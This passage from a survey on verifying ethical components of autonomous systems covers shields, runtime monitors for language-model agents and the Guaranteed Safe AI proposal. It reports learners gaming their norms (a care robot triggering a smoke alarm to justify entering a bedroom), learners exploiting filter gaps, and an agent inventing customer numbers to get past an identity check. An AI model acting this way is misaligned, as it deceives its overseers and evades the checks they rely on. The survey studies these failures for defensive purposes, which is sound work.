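False but plausible beliefs and overlooked options are the most serious entries on the list. In both cases, the monitor may detect nothing wrong, because detecting the fault requires information about the world that the system does not have. Extra sensors or a second planner would help only with errors that the original sensors or planner do not also make. Engineers have to estimate the remaining risk by testing the sensors and planners directly.

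### What a regulator would need

Certification is an independent body's judgement that a system complies with regulations. Fisher and colleagues stress that this judgement is legal, not scientific. It means the regulator has accepted the risk of using the system, not that the system is guaranteed to be safe. Fisher and colleagues add that certification often assumes that the hazards are finite in number, that engineers can identify them in advance, and that they will not change during the system's life. An autonomous system in an open environment may violate all three assumptions.

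In aviation, catastrophic failures typically have to be rarer than one per billion flight hours. That is about 114,000 years of flying, so test flights alone could not show that a single aircraft meets the requirement. A proof can help with the risk from the component's logic, but it doesn't give a failure rate for a camera or an engine.

The six conditions suggest what a regulator would need besides the proof:

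- the exact versions of the code and policy that the checker examined, and a record of who approved the policy;
- a map of every route by which software can command the motors;
- the assumptions about inputs, with a monitor for each where possible and a tested response to its alarm;
- error rates for perception and annotations, broken down by consequence;
- measured response times from decision to action;
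- tests of whether the planner finds acceptable options when they exist.

Breaking errors down by consequence matters because overall accuracy can hide the dangerous ones. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that misreads a give-way sign. Mistaking it for a stop sign may be far less serious than mistaking it for a 30 mph sign.

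How to combine such different kinds of evidence into one convincing argument is still unresolved, according to Farrell and colleagues' report from a 2024 workshop that Dennis and Fisher attended. They also say that existing standards fit poorly with systems that adapt, learn and work in open environments. Some guidance exists, such as the British standard BS 8611 on the ethical design of robots and IEEE 7009-2024 on failsafe design. The workshop's roadmap places common templates for evidence within the next ten years and broad regulatory acceptance more than twenty years away.

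### How far verified components have got

Published work up to 2026 consists mainly of simulations, laboratory robots and small demonstrations. None of the studies discussed here reports a verified ethical component in regular service, though companies may have systems they have not described publicly. The care-robot system of De Sanctis and colleagues is among the more developed examples, but its tests used simulated sensor readings, so they did not show whether the robot's beliefs would be true on a real ward.

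*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) suggests that difficulty in scaling up may hold back the deployment of formally verified ethical obligations. Scaling is a real obstacle for the proofs, as the Asimov robot's jump from two tasks to three showed, but it seems less of an obstacle for running the rules. In De Sanctis and colleagues' tests with artificial rule sets, the rule evaluator typically took less than 300 milliseconds for sets of around 300 clauses, and their care robot needed only about two dozen clauses.

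The conditions about the rest of the system look harder to meet. Farrell and colleagues find that autonomous systems have succeeded most clearly in closed factories and warehouses, where engineers can limit what the machine encounters. A robot faces more ethical choices in homes and hospitals, but it is much harder there to show that its beliefs are true and that the proof covered its inputs.

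## Keeping the guarantee when other parts of the system learn

Many robots use neural networks to recognise people and objects, and engineers may retrain these networks long after a proof is finished. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes two ways to verify a system that learns, which are to account for future changes in advance or to repeat the verification as the system changes. Which of these is possible depends on which part of the system learns.

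| What learns | What stays fixed | Conditions under strain |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, which supplies beliefs | The ethical component and its policy | Beliefs are true; inputs lie in the range the checker covered |
| The program that proposes actions | A filter that every action must pass | No action bypasses the filter; an acceptable option is on offer |
| The ethical rules | The mechanism that applies them | The policy is the one the checker examined |

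### Learned perception under a fixed component

TaxiNet is a neural network for an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. From a camera image, it estimates the plane's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it. This is a safety problem, but it has the same structure as the problem of verifying an ethical component that acts on beliefs derived from camera images.

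The network is too large to verify, so Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, leave it out. They start from the controller and a model of the plane's motion, and calculate which sequences of estimates would keep the plane safe:

1. They let the estimates take any value, however wrong, and send every run that breaks a safety rule to an error state.
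2. They hide the plane's true position, because a monitor would not know it.
3. They work backwards from the error state and mark every state from which no later estimate could prevent the error.
4. They rule out any sequence of estimates that could lead to an error. The remaining sequences form the assumption.

With three possible positions and three headings, the controller and motion model have 99 states and the assumption has 7. With 101 positions, the controller and motion model have 92,709 states, the assumption has 301, and the calculation takes 82 seconds on a laptop.

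The assumption does not depend on how the network works, so it stays valid when engineers retrain or replace the network. A monitor can compare the network's outputs with the assumption and abort when the outputs no longer fit it. Păsăreanu and colleagues confirmed with the PRISM model checker that the monitored system never breaks either safety rule.

The drawback is that the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network. The error rates printed with the small model, which come from 11,108 images, help explain why. A plane on the centre line and pointing straight ahead receives an unnecessary turn command in about one step out of three. If it ends up at the right-hand edge pointing right, the next command is wrong about one time in four, in which case the monitor aborts. The model does not cover what the plane should do after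 an abort.

The monitor can work from the estimates alone because the modelled plane starts on the centre line and each command moves it in exactly one way, so the monitor can calculate its true position. The sizes of the assumptions fit this explanation. With $n$ positions, every assumption in the study has $3n - 2$ states, apparently one for each safe combination of position and heading that the plane can reach. If a gust of wind pushed the plane sideways, the monitor would track the wrong position. The guarantee no longer depends on the camera, but it depends more heavily on the model of the plane's motion.

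This is a serious limitation for ethical components, because the aircraft's commands do not determine where people are. If the low-fuel aircraft's camera could be wrong in any way, no report of an empty field would be safe to act on, and the calculated assumption would allow only estimates that keep the aircraft from landing in any field. For beliefs about people, engineers instead have to estimate how often the network is wrong.

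The same calculation can show which errors matter. When the plane is at the right-hand edge and pointing right, three of the nine possible estimates make the controller turn left, as it should. Two of these three are wrong but harmless. Testers of an ethical component could likewise concentrate on errors that change its choice.

### Putting numbers on perception errors

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They therefore built a separate probabilistic model for each kind of light. For a plane that very probably starts on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, they calculated the worst-case probability of straying too far over two stretches of 20 steps:

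| Lighting | Worst-case probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Bright and dark data pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled figure is ten times the risk in bright conditions and slightly more than half the risk in the dark, so a regulator who received only that figure would learn little about the risk in either condition.

Watson and colleagues also give a rule for when nobody knows in advance how conditions will change. If the probability of error in each stretch is at most $\epsilon$, the probability over $k$ stretches is at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^k$. This limit weakens quickly as $k$ grows, so a 3% limit per stretch becomes about 70% over 40 stretches.

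These figures apply to one network and one set of images, so engineers have to measure them again after retraining. A new location can also make them invalid. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, address this with a two-layer guarantee. They first prove that the system is safe with probability at least $1-\beta$ if the new environment fits their model. They then use data from that environment to calculate a confidence of $1-\gamma$ that it does fit. If the images change, the confidence falls, which is more informative than a proof that no longer applies. They tested the method on a synthetic navigation task and a simulated hill-climbing car.

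Another approach is to correct perception while the system runs. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses a second program to work out which real situations could have produced each camera estimate. The car then acts on the most dangerous of them. In 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios where the original system had broken a safety rule, the correction prevented this in 33 (73%). Journeys in the corrected scenarios took 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 failures to the second program not correctly covering the possible situations. That program is itself a trained neural network, so these results are evidence from tests rather than a proof.

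Assuming the worst could also backfire with a strict ethical ranking. Suppose fog prevents the low-fuel aircraft from ruling out people at any of its three landing sites. If it assumes the worst, all three sites count as violating the gravest concern, so the choice depends on the next one, damage to infrastructure. The power-line field and the road both violate that concern, so the aircraft would land in the remaining field, where it has actually seen people. An ethical component would need to distinguish "people are there" from "people might be there" before engineers could safely add this kind of correction.

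Some newer systems act directly on a network's internal representations, which are long lists of numbers, without producing such named facts. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes writing formal specifications for these representations as an open challenge. An ethical component would need another program to translate the numbers into facts such as "a person is in the field". *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a monitor's validity also depends on that translation being correct.

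### A learned policy behind a shield

In reinforcement learning, a program learns which action to take in each situation by trying actions and receiving rewards. What it learns is called a learned policy, which is different from the ethical policy of written rules. A shield is a checked filter that blocks or replaces unsafe actions the learned policy selects.

A bridge scenario from Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, is a convenient illustration. A robot delivers a package across a narrow bridge and could knock people into dangerous water. In a simplified version, the robot moves 0, 1 or 2 squares per step. At each step, it can change its speed by at most one before it moves. A person stands ahead, and the robot knocks them off if it reaches their square. Engineers would construct the shield as follows:

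1. *Build an abstract model.* Each state records only the distance to the person and the robot's speed.
2. *Mark the bad states.* These are the states in which the robot has reached the person.
3. *Mark the states that make a bad state unavoidable.* At distance 1 and speed 2, the robot can slow down only to 1, so it will still hit the person. The program repeats this step until it finds no more such states.
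4. *Block actions that lead to a marked state.* At distance 3 and speed 1, speeding up would put the robot at distance 1 and speed 2. The shield blocks this, although the collision would come only one step later.

The unmarked states form what game theory calls the winning region, the set of states from which the robot can stay safe. If the surroundings can also act, a state belongs to the region only if the robot can stay safe whatever they do (*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, 2022). Winfield's consequence engine lacked this look-ahead when a safe move left the robot on the wrong side of the hole.

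Let $W$ be the winning region and $T(s,a)$ the set of states that action $a$ can lead to from state $s$. The shield allows the actions

$$\{a : T(s,a) \subseteq W\}$$

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) states the main theorem: if the system starts in the winning region $W$, every run behind the shield is safe, both during and after learning. This holds because every state in $W$ is safe and has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action keeps the system in $W$. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) adds that a shield built from the largest set of allowed actions interferes no more than necessary.

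The theorem holds for any learner, so engineers can retrain the policy without repeating the proof. They do need an accurate model of the dangers, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) identifies as the method's main downside. In the bridge example, the model assumes the person stands still. If the robot moves from distance 2 to distance 1 just as the person steps forward, they collide, even though the shield worked as designed. A more cautious model would allow for the person moving, but the shield would then block more actions and might never let the robot cross.

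Shields also cover only part of what an ethical component does. Like a component that can only veto, a shield cannot choose among the low-fuel aircraft's three unsafe landing sites. A basic shield prevents bad events but does not make the robot carry out duties, so Dargasz uses shielding for the rule against pushing people off the bridge and trains a separate network for the duty to rescue people from the water.

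Engineers could turn the rescue requirement into a safety rule by adding a deadline, such as "nobody is ever in the water for more than ten steps". The robot would then have to stay close enough to reach anyone who might fall in, so it might never deliver its package.

### Norms during training and checks afterwards

Engineers can teach a learner to avoid violations instead of blocking its actions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) does this with a program called a normative supervisor, which translates the current situation and the applicable norms into a deontic logic that allows exceptions. A theorem prover then determines whether an action breaks a norm, and the learner receives a punishment if it does.

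The learner treats avoiding violations as a separate objective from its ordinary task. Neufeld reports that the method worked with several learning techniques, regardless of the size of the punishment. This is an advantage because choosing the size would otherwise be another ethical judgement. However, the proofs cover only the verdicts on individual actions, so a policy trained on correct verdicts could still break a norm in a situation that was rare in training.

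Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, check the learned policy itself. In their example, a drone carries biohazardous material to a hospital. It gains 10 points for being at the hospital and loses 1 for being anywhere else, so it learns the shortest route. Wind makes it slip in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The designers also want it to avoid a children's playground with high probability, for instance in at least 75% of runs:

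$$P_{\geq 0.75}[\neg \Diamond\,\textit{playground}]$$

In their logic, an agent ought to bring something about if every policy that maximises its expected reward would do so. The first check therefore tests whether the rewards already give the drone the obligation its designers intended. In one of their small examples, raising the value of a single outcome from 7 to 10 changes what the agent is obliged to do. Because the obligation depends on the rewards, it is not an independent ethical standard, but the check can reveal that the rewards do not match the designers' intentions.

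If they disagree, a second algorithm gradually adjusts the policy to meet the requirement while keeping the expected reward high. The model checker can handle models with tens of thousands of states, compared with 54 in the aircraft study. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used it on small grid worlds and on simplified models of neural policies.

Both algorithms need a model of how actions change the world, and the result applies only to the policy they checked. If the drone keeps learning after deployment, engineers have to run the check again. The 75% requirement also permits a visit to the playground on one flight in four, so people still have to decide whether that rate is acceptable.

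### Whether a learner exploits the filter

If the filter wrongly allows an action that earns more reward, training will make the learner choose it more often. A filter that misses one harmful action in a thousand when actions are random could miss most of the harmful actions that a trained learner prefers. Engineers should therefore measure the filter's error rate again after training, using the actions the learner now chooses.

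The rules can contain loopholes even when the filter applies them correctly. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) built a learner whose advisors represent different stakeholders and argue about whether a norm applies in the current situation. While developing it, Alcaraz identified a problem called norm avoidance, in which an agent games its norms much as other learners game their rewards. In one form, the agent exploits an exception by bringing about a situation in which the norm no longer applies.

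Suppose a care robot must not enter a bedroom while the patient is asleep, unless the smoke alarm is sounding. If entering earns a reward for finishing the cleaning, the robot might learn to set off the alarm. The filter would then correctly find that the exception applies. A proof that the filter follows its rules would not reveal the problem, but a scenario check could. In the notation used for the smart home, it might require

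$$\Box\,(D\,\textit{sound\_alarm} \rightarrow B\,\textit{smoke})$$

This says that the robot attempts to sound the alarm only if it believes there is smoke.

Norm avoidance can be hard to distinguish from an innocent side effect. Alcaraz's test cases vary whether the agent or something else lifts the norm and whether the agent could reach its goal without breaking any norms. In some cases, the agent can reach a second goal only by passing through a state that lifts the norm. Forbidding every such state would also prevent legitimate work.

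There is still little evidence about how common these problems are. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* reports that shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and that shielding improved learning in most cases. These results are encouraging, but they don't show whether a learner has found gaps in the shield's model. Alcaraz's work is a reason to take the exploitation of such gaps seriously, but it doesn't establish how often this would happen in a deployed robot.

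### When the ethical rules are themselves learned

If a system learns its ethical rules, its policy can change after the checker has examined it, so the earlier proof may no longer apply. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (2019) describes a program that learns from examples what makes a message to customers unethical, such as exploiting their emotions or spreading false beliefs. The program stores what it learns as a logical rule and revises the rule when a new example does not fit. People can read the revised rule, but each revision could also change the program's verdict on cases that nobody is looking at.

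Dennis and Fisher suggest rechecking the system against standard scenarios. For this, the system would store its learned rules or priorities in symbolic form, and it would flag any user preferences that appear to conflict with standard ethics. They have not built such a system.

Some learned changes would not need a new proof. The checker for the robot with Asimov's laws covered every possible result of comparing two tasks. If the robot learned a new threshold for how close a human may come to danger, the proof would still hold, because the threshold only affects which of those results the component receives. The scenario checks would still be necessary, because the robot might behave worse. If the robot learned to put obedience above human safety, both the proof and the scenario checks would have to be repeated.

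Verification time depends on the size of the component. The robot's three-task check took about three days per property, which is too long for a system that learns from its users every evening. Scenario checks may be faster because they fix some of the facts.

The system also needs a policy for which rules to follow while a check is running. It could use the new rules before they have been checked, or keep the old ones and perhaps repeat a mistake that a user has just corrected. Keeping the old rules seems the better default when a change weakens a protection, while a change that only adds caution could take effect sooner. Even added caution can do harm, though, as the smart home that refused to evacuate shows.

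Some bad rules would pass every scenario check. Suppose a smart home learns from complaints that its residents hate being woken at night. The standard scenarios include a fire, so the check would catch a rule that let residents sleep through one. But if nobody had written a scenario for carbon monoxide, the home could learn to delay that alarm and the check would miss it. Harmful changes could also build up gradually, with a slightly longer delay after each complaint. A fixed list of scenarios would not detect this until the delay crossed a limit that one of them tests, so it would help to compare each new version with the original rules as well as with the previous version.

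Dargasz's thesis describes a working prototype in which feedback changes the rules. The robot stores default rules, such as "if a person is in the water, rescue them", and priorities for when two duties conflict. At first, the robot may have no rule about drowning and continue with its delivery. A "moral judge" then gives the robot feedback that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds the rule. In the experiments, the judge was a rule-based program. Dargasz reports promising initial results in simulation, along with limitations in the design and implementation.

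This method can learn duties that the designers left out, but the correction comes only after the robot has failed to act. A standard scenario with a drowning person could reveal the missing rule before deployment. Scenario checks would also expose controversial priorities. According to Dargasz, a robot that has learned to put rescue first and pushes one person off the bridge to save another is arguably reasoning soundly. Many people would disagree, and a scenario check would at least let them consider the question before the robot acted.

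Formal Raising, proposed by Drechsler and Plump, would instead use formal checks throughout training. A verifier would check candidate actions against explicit ethical properties, and the learner would use the verdicts as examples or feedback. If two actions violated the same properties, the verifier would report that it could not choose between them, and a teacher could then add an example or a new property. A fixed list of scenarios cannot direct human attention to cases the rules do not settle, but this process would.

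So far, Drechsler and Plump have built only a small program that compares actions, and have only outlined the training process. That process would have the same gap as Neufeld's supervisor, because correct feedback during training does not prove that the finished network will behave correctly. They acknowledge that keeping strict rules strict during learning is difficult, and consider it unrealistic to verify the internals of arbitrary large language models with current techniques. They suggest verifying the parts around the model instead, such as its tool calls, memory operations and most safety-critical decisions.

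## Keeping the guarantee when the system makes open-ended plans

In the aircraft studies, the ethical component ranked only the plans that an outside planner sent it, using the planner's labels. Each scenario had so few routes that a person could check every label by hand. A planner that can combine dozens of actions in any order produces more plans than anyone could read, so another program has to label them. The proof about the component is still valid, but the guarantee now depends on labels that nobody has checked.

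### Three failures that leave the proof intact

Suppose a home-care robot must ensure that a patient takes their tablets. The planner proposes asking a neighbour to visit every morning and telling the neighbour what the tablets are for. The labels cover collisions, property damage and missed medication, but not privacy, so the plan is recorded as having no violations and the component ranks it above any plan with even a minor one. Even if a model checker has tried every combination of labels, it will miss any harm that has no label.

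A privacy label helps only if some program can tell when to attach it. Dennis and Fisher point out that simulation can predict safety outcomes but is a poor way to detect risks to people's autonomy. They think that simulating how information spreads might reveal privacy risks on social media, but probably not within a family or among health workers. They propose a separate program for each ethical concern, each with its own method, and an "ethical arbiter" that compares the results, although someone would still have to identify the concerns.

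Distinguishing "no violation found" from "not checked" would also help. The component could then refuse any plan containing an action that no labelling program has assessed, or pass the plan to a person. But it would refuse many of the planner's most original ideas, including good ones.

A plan can also cause harm through steps that are harmless individually. Suppose an assistant may order one pack of painkillers at a time, and the planner orders a pack from each of twelve pharmacies. Each order is within the rules, but together they put a dangerous quantity in the house. The component could store a running total among its beliefs and veto any order that would push the total over a limit. The designers would have to know in advance which quantities to count, and if several assistants can place orders, the assistants would need to share the total.

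Finally, a permitted step can leave the system with only bad options. Suppose a delivery drone takes a permitted shortcut across a lake. A headwind drains its battery, and by the far shore it can reach only a crowded beach or a busy road. The component correctly picks the less bad of the two, but taking the shortcut was the decision that mattered. The consequence engine has the same limit, as Dennis and colleagues acknowledge. A shield looks ahead, but it needs a model of where every action leads, which an open-ended planner often lacks.

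Labelling whole plans instead of single steps, as Ethan's planner does, would catch the twelve orders and the drained battery if the annotator could predict them. But agents often abandon a plan halfway, as the aircraft did when the intruder matched its left turn. The next plan then starts from wherever the last one stopped, and nobody has labelled the combined sequence.

### How search finds the annotator's mistakes

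The more plans a planner considers, the more likely it is to come across a harmful one that the annotator misses. Suppose the annotator misses 2% of harmful plans, its errors are independent, and harmful plans score best on the task. The component prefers plans without violations and, among those, picks the one with the highest task score. If the planner produces $n$ harmful candidates, the probability that at least one gets through is

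$$1 - 0.98^n$$

Whenever one does get through, the component picks it, because it appears to be harmless and has the best score.

| Harmful candidates | One annotator that misses 2% | Two independent annotators that each miss 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 87% | 4% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 33% |

The annotator is equally accurate in every row. An engineer who tested it on single plans would find that it catches 98% of harmful ones, but would learn little about how often the whole system chooses a harmful plan. To keep that risk below 1% with 100 harmful candidates, a single annotator could miss only about one harmful plan in 10,000.

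The result depends heavily on the assumption that harmful plans score best. This is plausible for some tasks, since skipping a safety check saves time and misleading a customer can close a sale. If task scores were unrelated to harm and one candidate in ten was harmful, the component would choose a harmful plan only about 0.2% of the time, regardless of the number of candidates. In an emergency, however, a harmful plan may not need a good score, because if every correctly labelled plan violates something, a missing label is enough to rank a plan first.

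The risk also depends on whether the annotator's errors are independent. If the annotator either caught all the harmful candidates for a task or missed them all, the risk would stay at 2% however long the planner searched. Real errors are probably partly shared, because an annotator tends to make the same mistake on variations of one plan. Shared errors limit how much a longer search raises the risk, but a planner that learns from experience could exploit the same gap in every task.

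The 2% is invented, but some real checkers miss more. Dantas and colleagues report on a study in which one language model criticised plans for physical tasks and found at most 90% of the faults. Those faults were not ethical violations, but if an annotator missed 10% of harmful plans, at least one of ten harmful candidates would get through 65% of the time. As with a filter on a learned policy, engineers should test an annotator on the plans that the planner prefers.

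### Rules for agents built on language models

Many newer planners are agents built on large language models. The model reads a request, calls a tool such as a customer database or a payment system, reads the result, and decides what to do next. Each call has to pass through ordinary software, which gives engineers a place to check it.

A rule for a customer-service agent might be that it refunds a customer only after checking their identity:

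$$\Box\,(\textit{refund}(x) \rightarrow \textit{identity\_checked}(x))$$

Here $\textit{identity\_checked}(x)$ means that the record of earlier calls contains a successful identity check for customer $x$. The enforcement software looks for this check in the record whenever the model tries to issue a refund.

Dantas and colleagues describe three systems from 2025 that check agents while they run:

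| System | How it works | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Engineers write rules that trigger a response, such as blocking or redirecting an action | Prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by embodied agents |
| Agent-C | A logic solver checks rules about the order of tool calls while the model is generating its next call | Raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 77.4% to 100% |
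| ProbGuard | A statistical model of earlier runs estimates whether a violation is coming | Cut unsafe behaviour by 65% in household agents, which still completed 80% of their tasks |

Agent-C also raised the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed, from 66.1% to 70.6%. When the model is about to make a call that breaks a rule, Agent-C has the model generate a permitted call instead of just stopping it.

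Other systems check before the agent runs. VeriGuard generates a policy for the agent, proves that it meets a formal contract, and uses it to filter the agent's actions, much like a verified ethical component. AgentVerify (2026) treats the language model as a part that could output anything and model-checks the finite program around it, much as a verification environment does for a BDI agent. Agentproof, the fast checker for workflow graphs, found that 55% of 18 workflows failed a rule about human checkpoints. It can check only a graph that exists in advance, so it doesn't cover plans that an agent makes while running.

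These systems establish less than a reader might infer from a figure of 100%. Agent-C's solver excludes tool calls that, given the recorded facts, would break the written rules. AgentSpec's percentages are test results, which show how a set of rules performed on particular tasks but do not prove that the rules prevent all harm. ProbGuard gives statistical bounds on the accuracy of its warnings, and these bounds depend on how well earlier runs represent later ones.

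The language model still interprets the situation. Suppose an airline waives its cancellation fee after a death in the family. The model reads the customer's message and records "bereavement: yes". The enforcement software can confirm that every waiver follows a "yes", but it cannot check whether the message justified that "yes". The model has the same role as the camera on the low-fuel aircraft, and the proof again covers only what follows from the beliefs the model supplies.

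Someone also has to turn the company's policy into formulas. Language models can help, but their formulas are often wrong. On one benchmark for translating planning problems into a formal language, GPT-4o's output was grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. Newer models may do considerably better, but a wrong formula can still cause the checker to pass an unsafe plan.

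### Blocked actions and unfinished tasks

Blocking an agent's unsafe actions does not ensure that it completes its task safely. Dantas and colleagues discuss a 2026 study of two language models on simulated customer-service tasks. The enforcement system blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. In one common failure, an agent could not get past an identity check, so it made up a customer number, and when the system blocked that, it made up another.

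This resembles the search example, except that the agent makes its attempts one after another and tries something else after each refusal. A filter that catches 94% of unsafe actions might therefore face many more of them than if the agent had given up. A simple way to catch the invented customer numbers is to compare each number with the company's records. Dantas and colleagues found no system that fully did this.

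The 5% figure is uncertain because it comes from a single study of two fairly small models, and nobody has replicated it. Dantas and colleagues give it their lowest certainty rating, as they do most results in their review, including the 100% compliance figures. They do cite a separate benchmark in which the best agent completed fewer than 40% of its tasks while obeying all the safety constraints. Agent-C's results suggest that the problem is not inevitable, since offering the model a permitted alternative improved both compliance and task completion.

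Plan length is a further limit. Dantas and colleagues report that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, whereas a realistic software task can take hundreds. A monitor can check action 200 when it arrives, but it cannot detect at action 20 that the agent is heading for a dead end. They conclude that no system yet gives a formal safety guarantee for a whole task.

### Guaranteed safe AI

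Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose proving what a system's actions would do in the world, instead of relying on labels or on rules about individual calls. Their design has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, for example by limiting the probability of a certain harm.
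- A *verifier* produces a proof or a numerical bound showing that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

In the painkiller example, the world model would track how many packs are in the house, and the specification would limit the total. The verifier would then reject the twelve orders even though each one is permitted. For the drone, the model would include wind and battery charge, and the specification would require a safe landing site within reach throughout the flight. A proof can then rule out accumulated harm and dead ends. However, if neither the model nor the specification covers privacy, the verifier will still approve the plan to tell the neighbour about the tablets.

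The proposal requires work that Dennis and Fisher deliberately avoided when they proved properties of an agent's beliefs. Dalrymple and colleagues also consider a version based on beliefs, in which a chatbot must never give advice that it "believes" to be harmful. They note that this would need a reliable way to extract the system's beliefs, which is difficult when the system is a black box. A BDI agent doesn't have this difficulty because it stores its beliefs explicitly.

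A sound verifier never approves a plan that breaks the specification inside the model, however many candidates the planner generates. The planner can still find plans that are safe in the model but harmful in reality, or that satisfy the specification but not what its writers intended. Dalrymple and colleagues relate the second problem to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They accept that a specification may have to be very accurate if the system plans well.

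They also allow for errors in the model, much as Watson and colleagues did for errors in perception. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan that is provably safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

If the model fails once in a thousand steps, this gives 90% for 100 steps but 37% for 1,000. The value of $\epsilon$ must also hold for the plans the planner selects, which may be the very ones the model gets wrong.

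### Can anyone model people well enough?

The main objection is that many serious harms depend on how people and societies behave, which nobody can model adequately. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, compares the proposal with existing uses of formal verification. Engineers verified the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that the program would run as designed, not that the rover would land safely. Dickson argues that for a chatbot that might spread misinformation, it is not even clear whose minds the developers would need to model, since a reply could end up in an email, a political speech or a post that anyone might read.

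In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds is not against formal verification in general, but would rather that effort went into identifying the threats directly.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated much of this. They doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and understandable to people. Instead, they suggest modelling each person as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. A model of a pedestrian would include every path the person could take without exceeding a certain speed, and the robot would have to be safe whichever one they took.

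*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* develops this reply with an example about viruses. Dickson argues that predicting how a new virus affects a person would require simulating a whole human body for years, when researchers in 2022 could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes. The paper responds that a safety check only needs to determine whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, which is easier. If none can, the virus cannot infect anyone. The check is more reliable because it is overcautious, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

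Such caution works well when the people in the model can do only a few relevant things, but badly for conversation. If the model lets a listener react to a message in any way, almost any message could lead to harm, so the verifier would approve almost none. Narrowing the possible reactions requires claims about psychology that are hard to establish. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what individual people do, unless those actions average out across a large group. It recommends the approach for electrical grids, supply chains and similar systems that people understand scientifically.

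A world model could therefore support an ethical component's labels about collisions, falls and power cuts much better than its labels about privacy, manipulation or autonomy. Dennis and Fisher made nearly the same division when they considered what simulation can predict. Dalrymple and colleagues include models of people and their preferences in their sketch for a self-driving car, but not in their sketch for a household robot. The robot's specification requires that no human comes to harm, yet its world model lists only the layout of homes, the tasks and the limits on the robot.

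Another reply is that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. This seems right, but it doesn't show that people could read or check such a model. The planner might predict people very well using a network that nobody understands, and a proof based on that network would be hard to trust.

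A more convincing reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. An auditor can then challenge, for example, an assumption about how fast pedestrians move. But explicit assumptions can still be false, and a precise-looking bound could give people more confidence than the assumptions justify.

Engineers can also require the verifier to prove less. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design with two controllers, one capable and one simple and cautious. The verifier only has to show that, for the next couple of steps, the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety. If it cannot show this, the cautious controller takes over. Provided that a safe fallback exists, this design avoids both long predictions and states from which the system cannot recover. A drone often has such a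 fallback because it can turn back, but an assistant that has told a neighbour about someone's illness has no way to undo the disclosure.

### Progress since 2024

Dalrymple also launched Safeguarded AI, a programme to put these ideas into practice at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives a budget of £59 million. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, in the hope of building agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

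The programme has since dropped its plans to fund a dedicated team to develop AI for this work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models seemed likely to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million moved from training AI to building tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before.

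ARIA has also cancelled a planned second round of projects on systems that combine software with physical equipment. It is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Some earlier work on physical systems continues. One team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of its supply chains.

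ARIA says it made these changes because AI advanced faster than it expected and because cybersecurity is both urgent and easier to specify, so they don't show that the critics were right about world models. But much of the new effort is going into software, where the rules of the "world" are largely known, and the harder question of how to model people has been tested less. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

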